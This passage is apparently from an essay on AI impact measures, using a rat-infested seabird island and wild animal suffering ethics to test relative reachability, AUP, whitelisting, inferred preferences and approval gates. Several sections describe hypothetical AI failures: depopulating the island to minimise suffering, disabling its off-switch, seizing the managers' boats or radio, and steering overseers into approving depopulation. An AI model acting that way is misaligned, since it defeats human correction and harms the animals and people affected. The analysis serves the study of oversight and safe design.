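Critics of intervening in nature often point to past disasters. New Zealanders introduced rabbits for food and sport, then stoats to control the rabbits, and the stoats ate native birds. In a doctoral thesis, *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, Katz (2025) replies that ecology was a young science then and that the people involved were not trying to improve animals' welfare. Nobody knows how these introductions affected total welfare, which can't be judged from the losses of native birds alone.

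The reply weakens the claim that intervention has always made animals worse off, but it is less effective against the charge of poor forecasting. The people who released stoats had a goal of their own and failed to foresee an important effect of pursuing it.

Katz also argues that waiting for better models has victims, because most wild animals die young under present conditions and will continue to while researchers study the problem. He compares this with pandemic lockdowns and military intervention against genocide, where many people accept serious risks because the alternative is so bad. He thinks the distinction between acts and omissions is decisive only when other things are equal. It would rule out an intervention that was as likely to harm as to help, but not one that there was better reason to expect would help.

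Much therefore depends on whether any intervention has better than even odds. Delon and Purves chose gene drives and turning predators into herbivores, neither of which has a track record in the wild. Rabies vaccination has one, and it is encouraging. *Tractability* (2023), a chapter of Catia Faria's *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, also denies that wild animal suffering is intractable. The two sides disagree less about particular projects than their titles suggest.

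Katz describes a further uncertainty. Researchers disagree about which animals can feel and how to compare suffering across species, so even a perfect forecast of animal numbers would leave the effect on welfare in doubt. This makes both the benefits of intervention and the harms of inaction less certain.

### Precaution in both directions

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check whether caution is only a preference for the status quo. People who think that raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they object to both changes, they need a reason to think the present amount is best. A LessWrong post titled *reversal test* quotes the rationale that a quantity with many possible values is unlikely to be at its best value already. *The reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the method to any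 decision about a continuous quantity.

A two-sided impact penalty applies whether the number of seabirds rises or falls. Its designer would have trouble explaining why the right number is the one that happens to survive the rats. But Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify preferring the status quo. One possible justification is that species in an ecosystem have adapted to one another, so a shift in either direction could do damage. This supports the status quo more on grounds of stability than of welfare, because an ecosystem can be resilient while most of the young animals in it starve.

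The designer can also defend the penalty on the grounds that the system cannot tell an improvement from a mistake, even if the present state is not the best one. But then the size of the penalty should depend on how well people can forecast the result. Conservationists have learned a good deal from hundreds of rat eradications, yet a fixed β penalizes the latest one as much as the first.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Strong forms of the principle forbid an action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein argued that every option, including doing nothing, carries such a risk, so the principle forbids them all. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, often because they assume that nature is benign.

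On the island, poison may kill other birds, a fence may fail, and doing nothing lets the seabirds die out. Delon and Purves discuss a similar problem, the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that their argument makes every policy uncertain, including non-intervention. They reply that interventions which weaken resilience add more uncertainty than others. They also concede that their argument might undermine many ecological projects unrelated to suffering, unless other values justify those projects.

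An impact penalty with an inaction baseline avoids this paralysis because it charges nothing for inaction. But the designer has then favoured inaction before anyone has compared the risks. A better use of precaution would identify the kind of mistake people most need to avoid and apply the same charge for it to every option, including inaction.

### Charging for lost options

Katz thinks this mistake is irreversible change. He compares species, soils and food webs to Lego pieces. People know little about how to build an ecosystem in which animals live well, but they may know much more later. Each lost piece reduces what they could build then. An intervention that turns out badly does less damage if people can still try something else.

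His rule, with the risk written as p, is:

expected welfare = W − p × irreversibility premium

W is the expected welfare benefit of the intervention, and p is the risk that it causes irreversible ecological change. The irreversibility premium is the future value of the options lost, measured in the same units as W. Unlike an impact penalty, the rule doesn't charge for the amount of change, so a million extra wildebeest incur no charge unless their arrival permanently removes something of future value.

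Relative reachability also penalizes lost possibilities, but in its basic form it gives every lost state the same weight. The premium for irreversible loss instead depends on how useful the lost thing is expected to be. Katz gives a high weight to beavers, which reshape their surroundings and do little direct harm to other animals. He gives a low weight to the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* because other species could probably take over its ecological role.

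The thesis contains an earlier draft of an article that Katz published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in May 2026 as *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*. According to Faunalytics, the published version adds a second charge, the disturbance-induced welfare penalty. Major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed fast, mature early and die young. If those animals have worse lives, a disturbance can increase suffering even when people can later undo it. Written as a subtraction, with D for this penalty, the fuller rule is:

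expected welfare = W − D − p × irreversibility premium

Two invented cases show how the premium works. D is set to zero in both.

| Intervention | Benefit (W) | Risk (p) | Premium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate a parasite | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Eradicate predators | 100 | 0.6 | 500 | 100 − 300 = −200 |

The predator plan has ten times the projected benefit of the parasite plan but still fails by a wide margin. It would pass if either the risk were below 0.2 or the premium were below about 167. The parasite plan would fail if D were greater than 8.

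These verdicts depend heavily on numbers that nobody can measure yet. Katz acknowledges that near-term decisions will have to use best guesses for the premium. Eradicating the parasite worldwide is itself irreversible, so a risk of 0.1 makes sense only if it refers to other, unintended losses and the parasite has no future value. If the parasite had a future value of 1, its certain loss would reduce the result from 8 to 7.

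### What the rule permits

Katz favours interventions whose expected welfare gains are large relative to their ecological risks:

- Vaccination against the worst diseases. Candidates include chronic wasting disease, which causes deer to decline over 15 to 34 months, and myxomatosis, the disease that rangers spread on Macquarie Island to control rabbits.
- Removal of parasites with minor ecological roles. Warble fly larvae burrow through the tissue of cattle and deer without killing them. Farmers have largely cleared the fly from domestic herds with no known cascade of effects.
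- Work in cities and other heavily altered places. These have fewer species found nowhere else, so a local loss is less likely to be a global one. Fertility control, food and disease protection are among the options there.
- Trials on islands or in fenced reserves that resemble ecosystems elsewhere. The boundaries contain mistakes, and the results can improve later forecasts.
- Restoration that favours ecosystems with better lives. Faunalytics reports that the published article suggests shifting the mix of species towards longer-lived animals.

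He combines several of these with fertility control, because food or vaccines alone could let a population grow until hunger stops it. He also considers rescuing individual animals an unreliable way to reduce overall suffering, because each survivor may compete with others for food.

He rejects eradicating most predators and using gene drives to modify whole ecosystems, at least in the foreseeable future. He also thinks it is too risky to release ordinary gene drives on a large scale today. Some newer designs might be acceptable in small trials. A daisy-chain drive, for example, stops spreading after a certain number of generations.

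Removing the island's rats would probably pass the irreversibility test. Rats live all over the world, so losing one island's population would take almost nothing away from future managers. Katz opposes killing as a means of population control for other reasons, arguing in an earlier chapter of the thesis that lethal methods harm too many animals and violate their basic rights.

### Lasting benefits and reversible mistakes

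Preferring reversible interventions has a drawback, because the ones that people can easily undo often wear off by themselves. *Persistence and reversibility* (Eckerström Liedholm, 2019), a report for Wild Animal Initiative, analyses this tension. Persistence is the expected duration of the difference an action makes. If someone plants a forest where one would have grown anyway 25 years later, the planting makes a difference for only 25 years.

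Reversibility is the share of an effect that would be worth undoing if the result were bad. In the report's example, people dam a river to create wetland and regret it. Removing the dam drains 95% of the flooded land, but the remaining ponds need expensive canals. If the money would do more good elsewhere, the project is 95% reversible. With r as the share undone, the best choice is the r that maximises:

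r × V − C × E

V is the value of undoing everything, C is the cost of undoing a share r of it, and E is the good that each unit of money would do in its next best use. C usually rises faster as r approaches 1, so undoing everything is rarely worthwhile.

Large interventions tend to last longer and to be harder to reverse, since they are more likely to push an ecosystem past a threshold. Eckerström Liedholm recommends looking for exceptions, whose effects would continue without upkeep but could still be stopped. Screwworm control in Panama doesn't qualify because it needs upkeep, and the fly advanced after the barrier of sterile males broke down. Gene drives might eventually meet both conditions, since a drive could last for hundreds of generations and researchers are developing second drives that overwrite the first. But Eckerström Liedholm calls any immediate release in the wild "highly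 negligent", and Delon and Purves point out that restoring a gene would not necessarily restore the ecosystem.

Reversibility is useful only if future people are able and willing to use it well. They may have better moral views than ours, which is a reason to leave decisions open to them, but they may also have worse ones and undo something good. If humanity dies out or loses its technical abilities, nobody will correct mistakes, and benefits will last only if nature sustains them.

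Extinction may combine the drawbacks of both kinds of intervention, because the lost species cannot return but another may take its place and cancel the benefit. Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of a parasite whose extinction helps its hosts only until a new parasite fills the gap. If this happened early enough to reduce the benefit in the invented parasite case from 10 to 1, the charge would still be 2 and the result would be −1.

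### The value of waiting

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its costs are uncertain. If better information will arrive later, being able to act on it has value, and developing now gives that up. The result holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome.

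Suppose an eradication has a 60% chance of a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of a harm of 10. Acting now has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If a study would reveal which outcome to expect, managers who waited for it would go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The option to wait is therefore worth 4, and they should wait unless the delay causes a loss greater than that.

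That value comes entirely from learning, so if people learned nothing from the study, waiting would be worth no more than acting now. Delon and Purves suspect that further research might do little to make wild animal suffering tractable, although they leave the question open. If they are right, large benefits are less likely, and the argument for preserving options until people know more is also weaker.

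Eckerström Liedholm treats delaying an irreversible act as a highly reversible intervention, since people can still act later if they want to. As a rule of thumb, delay works best when uncertainty is high and waiting does little harm. In Arrow and Fisher's case, an undeveloped area can still be developed or preserved. But on the island, managers who wait too long lose the seabirds and the option of saving the species.

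### Extinctions that inaction allows

A charge for irreversible loss must therefore also apply when the system does nothing. Otherwise the system would be charged for wiping out a species but not for letting one disappear, although future managers would lose the same options either way.

The island example shows the difference. Suppose the island's seabirds and lizards live nowhere else, and the designer sets a premium of 20 for losing the seabirds, 10 for the lizards and 0 for the rats. The premiums reflect the value of the species themselves. The task rewards are unchanged and measure only the reduction in suffering. All losses are certain, so p is 1, and D is again zero. The last three columns show the task reward minus the charge.

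| Plan | Species lost | Charge only for losses the system causes | Charge for every loss | Premium based only on future suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | seabirds | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Fence the rats away from the nests | none | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove the rats | rats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the lizards | seabirds, lizards | −7 | −27 | 3 |
| Depopulation | all three | −5 | −25 | 5 |

With either charge based on the species' value, the system removes the rats. With the inaction baseline and the same suffering-minimising reward, no choice of β achieved this. The change works here because the designer decided that the lizards, but not the island's rats, matter to the future.

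Penalizing inaction makes a difference when the rats cannot be removed, for example because they avoid the bait. A system penalized only for the losses it causes would then do nothing and let the seabirds die out, whereas one penalized for every loss would build the fence, even though the surviving seabirds add to the total suffering.

This resembles using the starting state as the baseline, except that setting the rats' premium to zero removes any incentive to save them from extinction. The system would still have a reason to prevent the extinction of every valued species within its reach. A capable system could reach many species, so the designer would also have to limit the area where it may act.

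### When no animals remain

The table's last column shows a more serious failure. The premium in Katz's rule measures the future welfare lost. For a system that counts only suffering, that welfare consists of future reductions in suffering, and depopulation rules out none of these, so the premium is zero.

The premium is the best future score the system could reach before a loss, minus the best it could reach afterwards. An empty island has the maximum score of zero, so the premium for emptying it cannot be positive. Option value disappears too, because no discovery about lizards could make an inhabited island score higher than an empty one under such a system.

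The disturbance penalty doesn't close the gap. It applies to a shift towards animals with short, harsh lives, so it would count against a plan that killed the large animals and left the fast-breeding ones to multiply. But it doesn't apply when no animals are left, so it could discourage a partial depopulation more than a complete one.

The premium could still be positive if the island's animals might reduce suffering elsewhere, or if they kept out newcomers that would suffer more. But whether either condition holds depends on the particular island, so a designer could not rely on them for protection.

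Katz assumes a different objective, welfare, when he proposes the rule, and his argument about building blocks concerns future ecosystems in which animals flourish. If enjoyment counts, emptying the island destroys the chance of good lives there. Suppose depopulation would end a welfare deficit of 5, and future managers might instead create lives worth 40 in total. With a 30% chance of success, that option is worth 12, enough to block depopulation. With a 10% chance it is worth only 4, so the rule would still allow depopulation under pessimistic assumptions about wild lives and future technology.

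### Basing the premium on another value

To stop a system that counts only suffering, the premium must be based on something other than suffering. Sandler and Palmer note that conservation has historically focused on species, communities, systems and processes instead of individual animals. A premium based on species survival would protect the island's seabirds and lizards, as the table shows.

A charge for irreversible loss would not protect common animals. On an island where every species also lives elsewhere, a local extinction causes little or no irreversible loss, so the charge for depopulating the island would be close to zero. Katz's criteria for a safe trial, an isolated place with close equivalents elsewhere, describe the places where such a charge protects least against depopulation.

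A system could also avoid the charge on the original island by keeping a few animals of each species in captivity. If it keeps one in a hundred, and these suffer as much as they would in the wild, the remaining suffering is 0.06 and the plan earns 4.94. There is no charge for irreversible loss, because no species has died out and future managers could breed the animals again. Removing the rats earns only 1, so the system would instead empty the island and keep the few captive animals.

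A premium based on wildness would count captivity as a loss. But Delon and Purves explain that, on some views, any human interference reduces nature's value. A charge based on such a view would apply to vaccines, fences and rat removal, so it would again deter beneficial interventions along with harmful ones.

A narrower option is to charge for every loss of a valued population living freely on the island, whether or not the species survives elsewhere. With premiums of 20 for the free-living seabirds and 10 for the free-living lizards, the captive plan falls to −25.06 and removing the rats stays at 1. The designer would have to set a premium for every population within the system's reach, including pigeons and mice, and the system could still remove all the animals from any place where their premium was zero.

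## Penalising only harmful change

A separate penalty for each valued population applies when a system reduces that population, but never when it increases it. An overall impact penalty can work the same way if it counts only harmful changes, so the seabirds' recovery would not add to it. But someone has to decide what counts as harm, and a poor definition can exempt depopulation as well as recovery.

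Designers have three main options. They can treat every lost possibility as a harm, list the harmless changes and penalise all others, or state a standard of value and penalise whatever falls short of it.

### Lost options

Relative reachability requires the least from the designer, who supplies a baseline and a description of the world's possible states without having to judge which are good. But it penalises the system even for ruling out possibilities that people would be glad to lose, such as the return of the island's rats.

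*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem in a gridworld with a toy train. The train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and nobody replaces the used ones. The robot's task was to keep the train running and wait at a purple door. With relative reachability, it managed this only when β was small, because using a battery was a permanent loss of options, even though batteries are meant to be used up, just as the bait is meant to kill the rats.

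### Gains in power

The gridworld tests showed that a one-sided measure also lets a system disable its off-switch without penalty. Turner and colleagues made AUP two-sided to discourage this, because people must remain able to correct a system that has the wrong goal.

Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the system stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, as in the AUP experiments. Staying on permanently is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and being switched off is worth 0. Disabling the off-switch therefore gives a two-sided deviation of 250 and a one-sided deviation of 0.

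The two-sided measure also has to look far enough ahead. If the system could still disable the switch one step later, waiting is worth 249, and comparing the two immediate choices gives a deviation of only 1. This is why the simpler version of AUP, which didn't plan ahead, left its off-switch alone only when β was high.

On the island, a system could gain power by taking control of the boats, the bait store or the managers' radio. A suffering-minimising system would have a strong reason to do so, because the managers would probably stop a depopulation if they noticed it. A penalty based only on lost species would not apply to any of these actions.

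A designer could split the measure so that it penalises gains in the system's own means but only losses in the ecosystem. Suppose it gives equal weight to four items: the survival of each of the three species, and the system's continued operation after the managers' planned shutdown date. Removing the rats has a deviation of 1/4. Removing them and disabling the off-switch has a deviation of 2/4, whereas a measure that penalised only losses would leave it at 1/4. The seabirds' recovery adds nothing to the deviation in either case. The split works less well for things that belong on both sides, such as a fleet of drones that can drop bait on this island or any other.

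### A list of permitted changes

Alexander Turner, one of AUP's designers, also proposed whitelisting, in which a system's designer lists harmless changes and the system is penalised for any others. The system divides what it observes into objects and assigns each one a probability of being a rat, a lizard, a nest and so on. An action that shifts probability from one identity to another is penalised in proportion to the shift, unless the list permits that change. Each entry applies in only one direction, so permitting a bare slope to become grassland does not permit the reverse.

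Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where the system could break objects on its way to a goal. An ordinary learning system broke more than 80 objects. The system with a whitelist broke none and finished every level when its simulated sensors were reasonably accurate, but it failed up to ten when they were very noisy.

Whitelisting is attractive because forgetting an item usually makes the system miss an opportunity instead of causing damage. The island's managers could whitelist killing rats but not killing lizards. The system could then poison the rats without penalty, but would incur one for every lizard it killed.

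Whitelisting might not penalise sterilising the lizards, however. A sterilised lizard is still a lizard, and its death from old age would have happened anyway. One version of whitelisting exempts each kind of change up to the number of times it would have occurred without the system. Fewer lizards would die on a sterilised island than on an untouched one, because no young would hatch, so this version would not penalise the depopulation.

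The designer could close that gap by treating fertile and sterile lizards as different kinds of object. But a fertility-control programme would then need permission to turn fertile lizards into sterile ones, and without a limit, that permission would cover every lizard on the island. To set that limit, the designer would have to decide how many fertile lizards the island should have.

Other failures also come from how the system divides up the world. Turner gives the example of a system that is forbidden to break a floor into tiles but comes to represent the floor as a set of separate tiles, so that removing them no longer counts as breaking anything. A system that came to represent a seabird colony as a collection of nests could remove the nests in the same way. The basic method also penalises changes regardless of who causes them, which gives the system a reason to stop people and animals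 from changing anything. The easiest way to avoid penalties might be to put every object into protective stasis, which on the island would mean caging the animals.

Turner and colleagues later raised a more general objection to a related scheme, that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints.

### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, whose paper includes the toy train, has argued that an impact measure can hardly be free of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the system able to do something useful. Meeting only two of these conditions is easy. If no plan can earn a reward above 1, a fixed penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction requires no human values and prevents every catastrophe, but the system never does anything.

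Shah thought the reasons to expect this conflict were strong enough that anyone proposing a measure should explain why they do not apply, though he did not claim to have proved the conflict unavoidable. Turner replied that an impossible problem is hard to tell apart from one that nobody has yet seen how to solve, and that premature pessimism of this kind had held back earlier work. He also argued that AUP partly reflects people's values without anyone specifying them. People tend to switch off a system whose actions they dislike, and being switched off changes what the system could achieve, so an action they approve of may incur a smaller penalty.

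Shah answered that if this effect is strong, the measure depends on human values after all. It also depends on what people can do with the off-switch. A system that knew people wanted it to stop an asteroid would still incur the full penalty for stopping it.

Krakovna, who shares Shah's doubts, told AXRP that she did not think it very important for a measure to be free of values. She was unsure whether teaching a system enough about values for an impact penalty would be easier than teaching it human values in general. She saw a benefit in keeping the low-impact term separate, because people could inspect it more easily than a single reward with everything mixed together.

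The one-sided measures support Shah's position. Counting lost options requires few value judgments, but it penalises killing the rats. A whitelist can exempt the rats because somebody has already judged them expendable. A designer who accepts that some value judgment is necessary still has to decide which one to include.

### When the standard matches the objective

The third option makes the judgment explicit. The designer supplies a score W that says how good a state is, and the penalty is:

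β × max(W(baseline) − W(actual), 0)

A plan incurs no penalty if it leaves W at least as high as it would have been without the system. The table applies two possible standards to the island, using an inaction baseline and the earlier suffering scores (1 for the seabirds, 2 for the rats and 3 for the lizards).

| Plan | Species left | Suffering | Added suffering | Fall in number of species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
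| Do nothing | rats, lizards | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence the rats away from the nests | seabirds, rats, lizards | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the rats | seabirds, lizards | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence the rats and remove the lizards | seabirds, rats | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Depopulation | none | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If harm means added suffering, neither removing the rats nor depopulation incurs a penalty. The fence, which kills nothing, is the only plan in the table that does. Raising β does not help, because depopulation has a deviation of zero.

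This would happen with any objective, not only one about suffering. When the standard of harm is the same as the system's objective, a plan that scores better than inaction on that objective cannot count as harmful. The highest-scoring plan is therefore never penalised, so the penalty never changes what the system does. Rewording the standard doesn't change this if it still ranks outcomes in the same order.

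If harm means fewer species, removing the rats incurs no penalty, since the seabirds take their place in the count, while depopulation incurs a penalty of 2β. This standard separates the two plans correctly. But with a β above 2, the suffering-minimising system would build the fence and exterminate the lizards instead of removing the rats. This earns a reward of 2 instead of 1 and incurs no penalty, because the species it saves offsets the one it destroys, leaving two species, as many as inaction would have left.

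Separate penalties for each valued species, like the extra penalties for irreversible loss, would prevent this exchange. But they would not protect the seabirds if impact were measured against an inaction baseline.

Counting species also blocks some plans that would reduce suffering and do little harm. Eradicating a parasite lowers the count by one, so the system would do it only if that ended more than β units of suffering. If β were 3, the system would not eradicate a fly that caused 2 units of suffering among the lizards.

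A one-sided measure can therefore restrain a system only if a source independent of the objective determines whether a change counts as a gain or a loss. That source could be people's past behaviour, the interests of others affected by the system, or several moral standards used together. Independence isn't sufficient, however, as the exterminated lizards show.

### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

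Shah and colleagues observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room and a vase in it is still unbroken, she probably took care not to break it. A robot could infer, without being told, that she values the vase.

The algorithm works backwards from the state of the world that the robot observes at the start. For each reward function Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the series of actions she could have taken that end in that state. It then picks the reward function that makes the state most likely, assuming that Alice usually but not always chose well. The robot optimises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the task reward.

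In the experiments, this approach distinguished wanted from unwanted side effects. The robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and that the train was running, and inferred that Alice was content to use batteries for the train. It kept the train running even when its task reward covered only the purple door, whereas a robot using relative reachability did not. It also walked around the vase and left the moving train alone, whereas a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state broke the train.

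The first paper relied on small gridworlds whose workings the robot already knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that knowledge with learned models and moved to simulated bodies in the physics program MuJoCo. Its algorithm could work out and reproduce a particular skill from a single state.

People's past behaviour can indicate whether a change is good or bad, and it is independent of a suffering-minimising objective. But it provides the least evidence about places where people have done the least. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot inferred almost no preference about it and broke it. A system could likewise infer almost no preference about the lizards on an island that few people visit, and the penalty would then not stop it from sterilising them.

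The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position. It then had to account for routes on which she would have met the vase and chosen to avoid it, so it avoided the vase too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference with a carpet. If it is untrodden, people must have kept off it deliberately. A system could similarly infer that people chose to leave an untouched island alone. But an island can also be untouched because it is remote, and the system would have to distinguish the two cases.

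If the inference protects the lizards, it may also protect the rats. Shah and colleagues found that the algorithm becomes more confident about what the robot should not do when it assumes a longer history, because people have had more time to make a change and have not made it. A system deployed on Hawadax Island just before the eradication might have treated more than two centuries of rats as evidence that people wanted them there, unless it also accounted for the fact that nobody could remove them for most of that time.

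Shah and colleagues acknowledge two related limits. The inferred reward will usually favour keeping the world as it is, which conflicts with any task that involves change. The algorithm also would not infer that people want things they did nothing to bring about. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human action. The same is true of much of what people value in wild ecosystems.

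### The interests of other agents

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take the sign from those whom the system affects. They want a system to consider the wellbeing of other agents and also of processes that merely react, such as climate and waterways. In one version, the system gains nothing from improving others' prospects but loses reward for damaging them. Apart from a discount for delay, its total is:

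α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

V(s) is how well some other agent can expect to do from state s, P(V) is the probability the system assigns to V describing that agent, s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the final one. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the system gives to itself and to others. The min(…) term makes the rule one-sided, because an outcome better than the starting state counts only as much as the starting state.

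Giving even a small weight, α₂, to others can prevent a large loss to them. In a gridworld where two agents needed the same key, the first agent returned it once α₂ passed about 0.011, using a version that also counted gains. This lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second agent's from −123 to −33.

The version that counts only losses was much less helpful in another test, where several agents in turn wanted to play with a doll. The first agent left the doll closer to most of the others when its rule was based on the average agent, and where the furthest agent had the shortest walk when the rule was based on the worst-off agent. When the rule counted only losses, it put the doll back where it had been, because anywhere else would have been worse for one of them.

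Nearly every ecological intervention has someone in that agent's position. Suppose the agents on the island are its three species, and each has an interest worth 1 in its own survival. Compared with the starting state, the seabirds lose 1 if nothing is done, the rats lose 1 if they are removed, no species loses anything if the fence is built, and the three species lose 3 in total if the island is depopulated. This ranking is sensible if the fence works. If it doesn't, the rule ranks removing the rats to save the seabirds no higher than letting the seabirds die out. The designer can break the tie by giving the rats a smaller coefficient, but the agents' interests don't determine that coefficient.

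They also do not define an interest. If V measures only freedom from suffering, depopulation leaves every species better off than before and incurs no penalty. If the agents are the individual animals alive today, depopulation by painless sterilisation also incurs no penalty, because each of them lives out its life and the young that would have hatched later do not count as agents.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how a system would acquire realistic descriptions of what others want, though they suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. They also point to the old philosophical problem of comparing gains and losses between agents whose rewards are in different units, and both problems are harder to solve when the agents are lizards than when they are people.

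### Several moral standards at once

A designer who distrusts any single standard could use several, and penalise the system whenever its actions cause a loss by at least one of them. This should catch depopulation, since it is acceptable under few standards. The table applies four standards to three plans for the island.

| Standard | Fence the rats | Poison the rats | Sterilise every animal |
|---|---|---|---|
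| No added suffering | loss | no loss | no loss |
| No fall in the number of species | no loss | no loss | loss |
| No killing | no loss | loss | no loss |
| No interference with nature | loss | loss | loss |

The first three standards are enough to block all three plans. Each plan fails exactly one standard, so the only option without a penalty is to do nothing while the seabirds die out. If the penalty applied only to plans that failed at least two standards, all three plans, including sterilisation, would go unpenalised. Adding the fourth standard would then penalise all three again, because each would fail two.

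Adding standards generally blocks more good plans. If each standard independently has a 20% chance of ruling out a good plan, the plan passes one standard 80% of the time, all five standards 33% of the time and all ten 11% of the time. Real moral standards overlap, which slows the decline but doesn't reverse it. Summing penalties across overseers, as Overman and Bayati do, tends to have the same effect, because an extra overseer can raise an action's penalty but never lower it.

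The designer could avoid the paralysis by weighing the standards against one another, for example by deciding that a lost species matters more than a poisoned rat. But this combines the standards into one, and people who disagree about poisoning rats will also disagree about the weights.

### Whether killing invasive animals is beneficial

Conservationists disagree about this. They have long killed animals that people regard as invasive, sometimes by methods likely to cause a good deal of suffering. Besides the rats and stoats of New Zealand, Sandler and Palmer mention cats and red foxes in Australia. The compassionate conservation movement objects to such killing because it holds that individual wild animals have intrinsic value and rights that conservationists should respect.

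Its supporters differ in how far they go. On the modest interpretation, conservationists should choose the available, effective method that causes the least suffering, such as quick-killing traps instead of anticoagulant poisons. Critics of the movement, including Hayward and colleagues in 2019, reply that conservationists have long considered welfare in this way. On the stronger interpretation, which Wallach and colleagues defended in 2018 and 2020, killing animals for conservation goals is wrong, but measures that cause little or no suffering, such as fertility control for overpopulation, are acceptable.

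On the island, the modest interpretation would not penalise removing the rats, although it may penalise the choice of poison. It might not penalise even that, since nearly all successful rat eradications on real islands used poison, and a trap that leaves a few rats alive is not effective. The stronger interpretation would add a penalty for every rat killed, whatever happens to the seabirds.

Sandler and Palmer compare the role of welfare in compassionate conservation to that of informed consent in medicine. Consent doesn't change the purpose of treatment or research, but it limits what doctors may do for that purpose. A one-sided measure likewise acts as a limit, because it penalises harm but doesn't reward help. It therefore suits people who think they have duties not to harm wild animals but no general duty to improve their lives, as most compassionate conservationists do.

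Advocates of reducing wild animal suffering believe in both kinds of duty and judge the examples differently again. Many would eradicate the New World screwworm if this caused no more suffering than it prevented, counting any suffering of the screwworms themselves, if they can feel. The same eradication would be a loss under a standard based on the number of species, and a ban on killing might forbid it.

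People disagree about what welfare is, and so about which changes are harmful. Recent animal welfare science emphasises how an animal's life feels to the animal. An older view in conservation emphasises natural behaviour with little human interference, and some philosophers add autonomy or dignity. A lizard on regular contraceptives and supplementary food might do well by the first account and badly by the others. Critics also think it is paternalistic to believe that people know best how wild animals should live.

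Public opinion also changes. Surveys in the United States have found that people, especially in cities, are moving away from the view that wildlife exists for human use and towards seeing wild animals as companions or fellow living beings. If that shift continues, a penalty that exempts poisoning today could conflict with public opinion before a long-running system finishes its task.

Conservationists agree more about depopulation. Traditional conservationists want to protect species and ecosystems, and compassionate conservationists share that aim but accept fewer ways of pursuing it, so both would count an emptied island as a loss. A standard that penalises depopulation could therefore find broad support, but exempting the poisoning of the rats would mean taking a side in their disagreement.

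## Letting people approve exceptions

An approval gate keeps the impact penalty in force until designated people agree to a particular plan, so nobody has to write a general definition of harm in advance. It relies on the fact that people who disagree about poisoning invasive animals in general may still agree about whether to do it on one island. But the gate works only if the designated people decide well, and a system that minimises suffering has a strong reason to get them to approve depopulation.

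### From proposal to monitoring

On the island of seabirds, rats and lizards, a gate could work like this:

1. The system proposes a plan, such as dropping rat poison in winter.
2. It forecasts the plan's effects, including those that nobody asked for.
3. The managers approve the plan, reject it or change it.
4. The penalty no longer applies to the effects they approved, but it still applies to all others.
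5. People watch the work and stop it if the effects go further than they agreed.

The fourth step needs a rule for lifting only part of a penalty. A simple one compares the actual island with two reference states and charges for the smaller difference:

penalty = β × min(deviation from the inaction baseline, deviation from the approved outcome)

Suppose the managers approve an island with seabirds and lizards but no rats. The table uses the earlier suffering scores, a β of 15 and the two-sided measure that counts reachable states.

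| Plan | Species left | Task reward | Deviation before approval | Deviation after approval | Score after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | rats, lizards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the rats | seabirds, lizards | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the lizards | rats | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Remove the rats and the lizards | seabirds | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Depopulation | none | 5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |

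After approval, the system removes the rats and stops there, as it would at any β above 12. Without approval, no β produced this result under the inaction baseline. The gate works because the managers have supplied the value judgment that the penalty lacked. Because the penalty uses the smaller deviation, the system still incurs no penalty for doing nothing, including if the managers change their minds.

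On a real island, someone would have to describe the approved outcome in much more detail. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to avoid this, which they illustrate with an AI that gives stock-market advice. If its owners' fortune grows tenfold in a year, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares the actual world with worlds in which the AI was never switched on but the owners made the same announcement after a lucky guess. The AI incurs no penalty for making them rich, since they are rich in both cases, but its other effects still count toward the penalty.

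The island's managers could announce that the rats are gone and the seabirds are breeding. People have cleared rats from hundreds of islands without AI, so it is easy to imagine a world with that announcement and no AI. The lizards would probably be alive in that world, so killing them would count as a deviation. The method is less suitable for an intervention that nobody has carried out, such as releasing a gene drive, because Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI.

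A gate can also exempt too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion of low impact on Arbital considers exempting everything that follows from completing a task. If the task is to paint all cars pink, this would cover people noticing the new colour, but also paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. On the island, it would cover a poison that stays in the soil and kills the lizards. Exempting only the effects on a list can exempt too little. Removing the rats from Hawadax Island also changed life on the seashore, and a system would have incurred a penalty for that unless somebody had listed it.

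### Deciding what to ask about

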